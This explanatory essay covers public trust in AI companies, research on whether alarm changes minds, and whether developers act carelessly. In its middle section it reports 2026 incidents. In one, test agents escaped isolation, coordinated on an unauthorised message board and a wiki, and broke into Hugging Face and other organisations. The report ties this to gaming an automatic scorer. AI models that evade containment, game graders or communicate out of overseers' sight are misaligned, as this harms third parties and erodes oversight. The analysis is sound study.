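# Do People Trust the Makers of AI, and Does Alarm Make Them Take the Risk Seriously?

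## What it means to wake people up to a risk, and how it is measured

People worry about very different dangers from artificial intelligence. Some worry about immediate harms, which AI already causes or may cause soon, such as lost jobs, discrimination, disinformation and harm to children. Others worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. The debate centres on the frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general models. Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could become extremely dangerous, and have continued to build and sell it.

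Two disputes follow from this. People disagree about the developers' motives. Critics accuse them of carelessness or of fear-based marketing, the alleged practice of stressing a product's danger to make it look powerful or to justify restricting it. People who take the dangers seriously also disagree about whether alarm helps. Some hope that a frightening enough message will "wake up" the public, and others expect it to leave people sceptical or numb. The disputes are related, because a listener who thinks the speaker is selling something has a reason to discount the warning, but they need different evidence. A pollster can ask people what they think a company wants. To learn whether alarm changes minds, a researcher has to compare people who received an alarming message with people who did not, and decide beforehand what kind of change would count.

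### From hearing about a risk to acting on it

"Waking up" to a danger can mean at least six things: having heard of it, believing in it, worrying about it, ranking it above other problems, supporting a policy against it, and acting on it. Risk perception is researchers' term for a person's view of how likely and how serious a danger is. Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among the most important problems. Policy support means saying one favours a rule or measure, which is much easier than voting or campaigning for it.

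Radon, an invisible, odourless radioactive gas that seeps out of the soil, shows how people can stop at different points short of acting on a risk. One homeowner has never heard of it. A second has, but assumes it affects other people's houses. A third believes his own cellar may have it but isn't particularly worried. A fourth worries about it, but less than she does about the roof. A fifth would like the law to require a test whenever a house is sold, but has never bought a test kit, which costs $10 to $50.

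*The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) divides the path from not knowing about a risk to acting on it into seven stages: unaware, aware but unengaged, undecided, decided against acting, decided to act, acting, and keeping it up. The fourth stage leads away from action, and people who reach it tend to dispute or ignore new information. People also slip back to earlier stages. *Wake Up*, a textbook chapter that applies the same model, calls the work of moving people toward action "precaution advocacy". People can know about a risk without engaging with it. In a 1986 survey of a high-risk region, all the respondents knew what radon was, but half had never thought about testing their homes.

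Weinstein and his co-authors also describe a field experiment in Columbus, Ohio, a city with high radon levels. All 1,897 homeowners in the study watched a general video about radon. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive a video about the local danger, a video on how to test along with an order form, both, or nothing more. Nine to ten weeks later, interviewers phoned to ask what they had done.

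| Starting point and later outcome | Nothing more | Risk video | How-to video and form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided; then decided to test or ordered a kit | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided; then ordered a kit | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Had decided to test; then ordered a kit | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The risk video more than doubled the share of undecided owners who moved closer to testing, but it did not increase their orders (3.5% against 5.1% without it, a difference chance could easily produce). Among owners who had already decided to test, more information about the danger made little difference, while instructions and a form quadrupled orders. The instructions targeted what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that a response would help and that one can carry it out. The researchers left out people who had decided against testing, so the figures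 don't cover anyone who has already dismissed the risk. Radon is also easier to act on than AI. A homeowner can deal with her own share of the danger by mail, whereas acting on AI mostly means voting, writing to a representative or joining a campaign, with no certainty that any of it will work.

Climate change is closer to AI because nobody can fix it alone, and a change in belief about it may not change even people's policy views. In the experiment behind *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, facts about the scientific consensus shifted beliefs in the short run, but did not raise the share of people who thought policy action was warranted or their willingness to donate real money. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics each read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change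 or an unrelated control article. The researchers measured beliefs, policy support, actions and donations separately. Belief in the urgency of the problem rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader to roughly the 59th percentile of the control group. The index of all four outcomes rose by only 0.07, so the other three changed little on average. A change in belief is therefore poor evidence of a change in votes, or even in stated policy views, and each has to be measured separately.

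### Warnings, demonstrations and incidents

People can become alarmed about AI through warnings, frightening demonstrations or real incidents. Warnings are the most common, and include open letters, speeches and interviews with chief executives. When a warning tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience, psychologists call it a fear appeal, and they have argued for decades over when fear persuades people and when it makes them look away. A frightening demonstration is a public display of a dangerous AI capability or behaviour, staged to raise concern. A real incident is harm, or a narrow escape, that nobody staged. People who take an incident short of catastrophe as evidence of something worse to come call it a warning shot.

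People who hear a warning have to take the speaker's word for it. A demonstration lets them see something for themselves, but someone chose the conditions, so a suspicious viewer can always ask how much of the danger came from the staging. Incidents aren't staged, but most people learn about them only through the competing explanations of companies, critics and officials. These forms can also overlap, as when a company publishes a test in which its own model misbehaved, which is both a warning and a demonstration.

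Researchers can study the effect of a written warning or a filmed demonstration better than that of a real incident, because they can randomly choose half of a sample to see the warning or film. A real incident reaches everyone who follows the news at about the same time, so researchers have to estimate its effect by comparing opinion before and after.

### Polls, and the wording of their questions

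An opinion poll asks a sample of people the same questions to estimate what a whole population thinks. The most reliable polls draw their sample at random from a list that includes nearly everyone. Cheaper ones recruit volunteers through online advertisements and reward sites, and according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), the errors of these opt-in polls may be twice as large on average. A random sample of about 1,000 people has a sampling error of plus or minus 3 percentage points. The real error is often about double that, because some people never answer, some have no chance of being selected, and some misread the question. Statistical weighting, which counts under-represented groups more heavily, corrects part of this error. International surveys of AI can also have samples that don't represent a country's population. Stanford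 HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that Nigerian respondents in one online survey of 47 countries were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

Wording can matter more than sampling. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 survey in which 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. Pollsters can test for such effects by asking a random half of the sample one version and the rest another. Answers to a question about "slowing AI" could shift in the same way, depending on whether it mentions lost cures, lost jobs or a Chinese lead.

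Measures of salience are especially sensitive to how questions are asked. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy as the issue that had mattered most to them when it was on a list they were given, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. A poll that lists AI among five national problems will therefore make it look more pressing than a poll with an open question. The order of questions also matters. In December 2008, 88% of respondents said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78% if they had not. Answering three questions about extinction may similarly affect how people respond when they are then asked how AI makes them feel.

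A third difficulty is that some respondents, especially the less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer gives them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed or disagreed that "AI requires regulation", a format that encourages agreement. To guard against this, they also had respondents choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, some of which put safety first and others innovation.

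In their data, people who saw AI as a high risk gave more support to regulation, while trust in technology firms had no significant link with that support. A poll like this cannot show that raising the alarm would raise support, because cautious people may both fear AI and like rules. In that case, frightening somebody else would not change their politics. Stanford HAI reports that excitement and nervousness about AI do not line up closely across countries, so worry is not simply the reverse of enthusiasm.

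### Survey experiments, and how much 500 people can settle

A survey experiment can test whether a message affects people's answers. Researchers randomly assign respondents to see different messages, or no message, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads cautious and carefree people roughly evenly across the groups, so researchers can attribute differences in answers to the message.

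Luck is the catch, and an invented example shows how large it is. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people read a warning about AI and the other 500 do not. Afterwards 230 of the readers (46%) favour slowing AI, against 200 of the non-readers (40%). The gap is 6 points. To see how much of it chance could produce, take each group's share, multiply it by what remains to make 1, divide by the size of the group, add the two results and take the square root:

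√(0.46 × 0.54 / 500 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 500) ≈ 0.031

This figure, the standard error of the gap, is 3.1 points. Statisticians usually go 1.96 standard errors above and below the estimated gap to get a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from about 0 to 12 points, so the result is consistent with a warning that has almost no effect or one that persuades nearly one reader in eight.

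The interval is wider if the sample needs weighting, which increases sampling error, as the polling firm Langer Research points out. A fairly ordinary 30% increase in variance would stretch it to between −1 and 13. Even if the warning had a true effect of 6 points, a study of this size would have only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance, meaning an interval that excludes zero. For a four-in-five chance, it would need roughly 1,060 people in each group. Measuring all six steps from hearing to acting also raises the risk of a false positive. If the warning did nothing and the six answers were unrelated, at least one would reach significance by luck about a quarter of the time. One modest study therefore settles little, and agreement between several is much stronger evidence than a striking result from any one of them.

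Even a large experiment leaves open whether its result holds outside the survey, where people can ignore a message. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) tests this by comparing survey experiments with real announcements. In April 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, issued an official warning about its finances. The previous month, two survey firms had given randomly chosen respondents a short passage with the key facts, including that Medicare's reserves would run out in 2018. Once the real warning was in the news, the firms asked the same questions of people who had not read the passage. In this comparison and a similar one on immigration, information inside the survey raised knowledge and changed attitudes, while the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They had some effect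 on people who had probably seen the coverage, but it was smaller than in the survey and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

Some survey experiments do match real-world behavior. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey experiments about which immigrants should receive Swiss citizenship with the results of local referendums, and the two matched remarkably well. Attention probably explains the difference from the Medicare case, since Swiss voters had to decide on the application in front of them, while Americans could ignore the news about Medicare. An experiment on an AI warning is closer to the Medicare case. It shows roughly how the warning affects people who read it, and the effect on a whole country is likely to be smaller.

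The remaining weakness is that most survey experiments ask their questions minutes after the reading. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* addresses the common criticism that these experiments uncover effects that are real but fleeting. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed respondents in several waves and found that a short article or video clip can still have an effect up to a week later. That is longer than critics feared but much shorter than an election campaign. Baum and colleagues also concluded that testing whether repeated doses add up would require an unrealistic number of people. So a warning that fades within days might still matter if it were repeated every week, but experiments like these are poorly suited to testing that.

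### Before-and-after surveys and focus groups

When an alarm lasts longer than a survey allows, or happens only once, researchers often ask the same people the same questions before and after it. *One-Group Designs*, a textbook chapter on research methods, lists other explanations for a change in the answers when there is no control group. Something else may have happened in between. The first questionnaire may have made people think about the risk. If the researchers picked people for their extreme answers, those answers will drift back towards the average on their own.

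*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among the audience of a talk at Harvard, the median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out others, such as people giving the answer they thought was expected. People who attend a talk on extinction are also not a representative sample of the public.

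A researcher who has ten polls from before an incident and ten from after it can see whether opinion was already moving, how far it jumped and whether it stayed there. With only one poll on either side, the researcher could mistake ordinary fluctuation for people waking up to the risk. Pew also cautions about election polls taken just after a dramatic event, which may catch a shift that is gone weeks later.

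In a focus group, a moderator leads a handful of people through a discussion and listens for the words and comparisons they use and the points at which they stop believing. Pew uses focus groups early on, to learn how people think about an issue or understand a question before it goes into a survey. The groups can bring out an objection that no pollster had thought to offer as an answer, for instance that a company warning about its own product must be after something. They cannot show how many people share that objection, because the groups are too small, their members influence one another, and people may nod at a frightening message just to be polite.

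## The charge that AI developers act carelessly, and the incidents of 2026

Critics who call AI developers careless, unlike those who suspect fear-based marketing, think that the companies mean their warnings and carry on regardless. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers say that their work could end in catastrophe.
2. They continue, largely because they expect rivals to build the same systems if they don't.
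3. Their precautions fall short of what they themselves call necessary.
4. A careful developer would wait.

Carelessness can mean negligence or recklessness, and some acts that look careless are gambles taken for a good reason. Suppose a lorry driver's brakes fail on a hill. If he never checked them, he was negligent, because he missed a risk he should have seen. If he knew they were worn and drove anyway to save a day, he was reckless. If he knew, but was taking an injured man to hospital and had no other way to get him there, many people would call the gamble justified. That defence works only if waiting would have been worse, and even then he could still be negligent by taking the hill too fast.

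AI companies that admit the danger usually defend themselves as the man with the patient would.

### What the developers say about the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat catastrophe as a real possibility. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of a break-in by its own models, that the models were reaching a level "that could allow for real loss of control".

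Some employees go further than their employers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested, so leaving probably cost him money. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as salesmanship, though he could still be wrong. KSAT, a Texas broadcaster, reported that people who had recently left AI companies also appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk in October.

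Other developers say much less. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found that the leaders of the French company Mistral consistently play down the risk and sometimes dismiss it. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's company. A developer that doesn't believe in a danger can be negligent about it, but not reckless in the lorry driver's sense.

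So the first step of the argument holds for Anthropic and OpenAI, but less well for the industry as a whole. It is also vague, because a warning that something "could" happen is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand, and a careful person might wait in the first case but not in the second.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it dropped it

For more than two years Anthropic had a written promise to stop, as its critics now demand, if its models became dangerous faster than it could put safeguards in place. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone produce biological weapons, and tied each to a stricter set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of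 more powerful models". Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. In May 2025 it switched on the level 3 safeguards, which mainly block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic explained that the thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before the trials finish.

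Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition", a phrase that covers both the fear that a less careful rival will take the lead and the fear of losing customers. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

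In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. The new policy lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to manage the risks adequately. Anthropic has therefore put in writing that its own plans fall short of what it considers adequate, at least for more powerful future models. This admission from one of the developers accused of carelessness strongly supports the third step of the argument.

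People disagree about whether the change was careless. One defence is that a pledge the company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, so it is better to learn that early. Anthropic also says it always planned the policy as a "living document". But a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when the company has strong reasons to continue, and competition was the most predictable of those reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause even if their competitors did not.

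Anthropic's old policy was partly an attempt to raise the alarm. The company hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, and that the world would clearly see the danger by the time the hardest safeguards were due. It now says this mostly didn't happen. Even its own staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they had a weak case to put to anyone else.

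### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than a dropped pledge of how carefully companies handle their existing systems, because dropping a pledge is a decision about future risks.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, each working through a long task on its own, and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

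OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that many of the agents had been given test problems that were impossible to solve, and looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer instead. The attack seems to have been mostly an effort to learn how the scorer worked. It was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check that the agents were trying to beat.

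The breach did real but limited damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted any of this, so the charge of carelessness depends on what its staff could have seen coming. OpenAI's account and the Axios report give this sequence:

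| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring picked up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the people who led the security response in July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
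| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal software service | The security team repaired the service, and testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI has reported no alert that staff linked to the attack | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Monitoring flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

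OpenAI did not know for nine days that its agents had attacked another company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), draws on a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct how OpenAI found out. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Most of this looks like negligence. Some people at OpenAI had seen agents breaking the rules in May, but the people deciding what to do in July didn't know what that meant. The decision of 27 June comes closest to recklessness, because staff looked at the suspicious activity and let the test continue, but agents leaving each other messages was weak evidence that they would attack another company. OpenAI admits some fault. Axios quotes its technical report as saying that early signals "could have triggered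 an earlier response", and the blog post of the same day used "should" instead of "could".

The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the system on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the investigation. The company reduced safeguards for the tests to learn what the models could do, which is a sensible reason to remove filters that hold a model back, but not to go without monitoring.

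OpenAI also found that its own training had probably made matters worse. Some agents had been rewarded after probing and exploiting their surroundings instead of doing the task as intended. Developers have known about this problem for years. OpenAI illustrated it with an earlier AI program that played a boat-racing game and learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

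Wijk and colleagues could check much of what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators stated that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and they acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Nearly all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are believable because they make the company look bad, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that they are complete.

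The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR now wants independent investigators to have much deeper access after such incidents, including the models, full records and interviews with staff.

### Other incidents, and the safety grades

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that two of its Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the public heard of it. Malicious software released by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, and according to Axios, Meta has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing. Several companies made the same kind of mistake within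 a few months, so one badly run team is an unlikely explanation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

Outside graders had given the companies low grades before most of this became public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4 (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

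The worst grades were for what the institute calls existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. No company got more than a C-. In the previous edition, all of them got a D or an F (Fortune, 2025), so there may have been a slight improvement. The reviewers set their own weights, and some are long-standing critics of the industry, such as David Krueger, who helped launch a 2023 statement on extinction risk. The grades are informed opinions about company practices and don't measure how likely a disaster is.

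A separate index by researchers at Stanford and other universities scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, although the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies.

Anthropic's two lists, OpenAI's missing monitors and the grades make the third step of the argument the best supported of the four. The companies' precautions fall short of what the companies themselves call necessary, and for the two leading developers the best evidence of this is in their own documents.

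### Disclosure, pauses and a shelved model

The companies' defenders can point to a good deal of restraint, and to steps that a company wanting only to hide its mistakes wouldn't take. OpenAI published a long technical report, let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts and later searched its records for other cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the Hugging Face case the most serious it has found, and is still working through about 50 petabytes of data.

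OpenAI hasn't always been so open. From mid-May its agents also used a German-language wiki as a message board and made more than 15,000 edits to it, as outside researchers documented in September. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI did not announce the episode. It responded to the researchers' report in a post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also did not tell the public until September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Disclosure is therefore voluntary, and the company decides what outsiders learn and when, unless somebody else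 finds out first.

In August OpenAI also announced that it had paused for two weeks part of the training of models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when, according to OpenAI, it met the new safety requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading developer holding back a model, in this case Astra, specifically because of its hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

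Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic at first said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's safeguards failed again in September, within a month of the big run restarting, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. Later that month METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from a pilot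 review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest evidence against the charge of recklessness. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product in the middle of a race with its competitors. A sceptic can reply that few customers would want such a model, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. Even so, a company that ignored known risks would have been more likely to release it.

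A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did well in an independent test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that it cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios run by the safety company Gray Swan, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are a reason to judge the companies separately.

### Would it help if one company stopped?

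The developers' main defence is the race argument. It can mean that a pause by one company would achieve little because the others would carry on, or, more strongly, that a pause would make things worse because less cautious companies would take the lead. Anthropic makes the stronger claim in its new policy, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead.

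Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if every company races. If one careful company stops and the chance falls to 9%, stopping helps a little. The company may still refuse, because it alone would bear the losses while everyone shared the benefit. That motive is understandable, and a factory that keeps polluting a river has the same one, but it doesn't make carrying on safer. If the chance instead rises to 11%, carrying on is safer and the gamble is justified. Suppose also that the chance would fall to 3% if all the companies stopped together. A careful company that carries on should then be working hard for a joint pause. Nobody knows the real figures, and the whole dispute may depend on whether the chance after one careful company stops is nearer to 9% or 11%.

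Some evidence supports the ambitious claim. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish safety plans. Anthropic credits its policy with some of this, and the company would probably have had less influence if it had built no models. But by mid-2026 four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause, and each retreat makes the next easier to defend. A careful company that builds strong models also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, thinks the race has become "more extreme".

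Every developer can also use the argument, which is a reason to distrust it. Each company has an interest in believing that it is the responsible one, and if they all believe it, nobody stops. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). He may well be right that others will get there soon, but people at other companies can say the same about OpenAI.

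The second step of the argument for carelessness is therefore accurate, since the companies do continue and do point to their rivals. The fourth step, that a careful developer would wait, depends on judgements about how dangerous the technology is, how much the careful companies improve the behaviour of the others, and whether the others would stop if one did. People with the same facts can reasonably disagree about all of these.

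They have less room to disagree about July. OpenAI would hardly have fallen behind by turning on a monitoring system it already owned, or by making sure that a warning from May reached the people in charge. After the incident, it introduced a rule that staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It could have had that rule in June. So even someone who fully accepts the race argument can conclude that OpenAI was negligent.

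The length of a pause also matters. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and still began to release Astra on 3 September, so a developer can evidently stop for a few weeks without dropping out of the race. A year's pause would set it back much further, so the argument that rivals leave it no choice is much stronger there. That argument would lose most of its strength if the rivals agreed to slow down together. The leading companies signed a joint letter on "pacing" in the summer, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its speed, but none of the companies has stopped. A company that turned down a real offer of a joint slowdown could no longer say that its rivals left it no choice.

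## What polls say people think AI companies want

Few people will read OpenAI's incident report or work out whether a pause by one company would help. Most judge AI companies by what they think the companies want, and in 2026 several pollsters asked about this. The answers show how suspicious people are, but not whether the companies deserve it.

### Four motives on a list

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,064 American adults for CBS News (2026) on 13–15 May 2026, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. One question was "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" Respondents answered yes or no to each of four endings.

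| Companies encourage AI's use to... | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% |

Respondents overall agreed most often with the two unflattering motives, but Republicans were most likely to say the companies wanted medical advances. Even so, three quarters of Republicans thought the companies wanted more power.

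CBS News' own write-up of its poll, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), describes power and replacing workers as "top motives". The poll can't support that description, because respondents didn't have to rank the motives. Someone who thinks the companies mainly want to cure diseases, but that they wouldn't mind some extra power, would say yes to both motives. The 78% figure is the share of people who see power as a motive, even if only a minor one.

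Since 78% said AI companies want power and 71% said they want medical advances, at least 49% must have said both. So about half of Americans, and probably more, think the companies want something for themselves and something good for everyone else.

Some of the people who said yes might not have named the motive unprompted, just as more voters in 2008 picked the economy from a list than named it themselves. In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans an open-ended question about what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, with follow-up questions based on their answers. In 1,184 interviews, 32% of people brought up the companies' responsibility and trustworthiness, a theme that included profit motives, and their comments were mostly negative. One woman did not "trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". More people (63%) talked about everyday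 uses of AI.

The two questions were different, so the gap between 32% and 78% doesn't measure the effect of the list. YouGov's participants had also volunteered to chat with an AI, so they don't represent the country, and software sorted their remarks into themes. Still, many of the people who said yes to CBS probably don't think first of the companies' desire for power when they think about AI.

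CBS also left "keep AI safe" and "make money" off its list of options. "Make money" might well have beaten all four that it offered. CBS asked why companies want people to use AI, so the answers are little evidence of whether people think the companies' warnings are sincere.

### The rules that companies propose

The question in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) comes closer to the warnings. It deals with regulatory capture, which happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves rather than the public. Verasight, a survey company that paid for this poll itself, questioned 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. It told them that AI companies had proposed regulations for the industry and asked which statement best matched their view of these proposals:

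- 43% said they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, by favouring established players and blocking competition.
- 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public.
- 15% said that public interest and self-interest counted equally.
- 33% weren't sure or didn't know enough to say.

Of the two thirds who gave an opinion, about 64% chose the cynical answer. The other third had good reason not to know, since the question didn't name a company or a proposal. Verasight's later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), calls the proposals "industry-drafted regulations", which sounds more like lobbyists writing the law than the question's wording did.

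Question order and events in the news may have made the answers more cynical. People had just rated their concern about AI helping to make biological weapons, launching cyberattacks and escaping human control. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Anthropic and the US government were also in a public fight at the time over the safety of a new model.

Verasight's mixed answer, "equally," fits only people who think the motives are about half and half. Someone who thinks a company is 70% self-interested and 30% public-spirited will probably choose the answer that 43% chose, along with people who think the safety talk is a complete sham. CBS recorded mixed motives but not their weights, and Verasight recorded the weights too crudely to distinguish most mixtures. A pollster could ask people to divide 100 points among the motives, but that is hard for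 respondents who have thought little about the subject.

The two formats even produce opposite results for young people. Under-30s were the age group least likely to tell CBS that the companies want power (71%, against 81% of those aged 45 to 64), but the most likely to tell Verasight that the proposed rules serve the companies (53%, against 39% of those over 65). Part of the reason is that more older respondents told Verasight they weren't sure.

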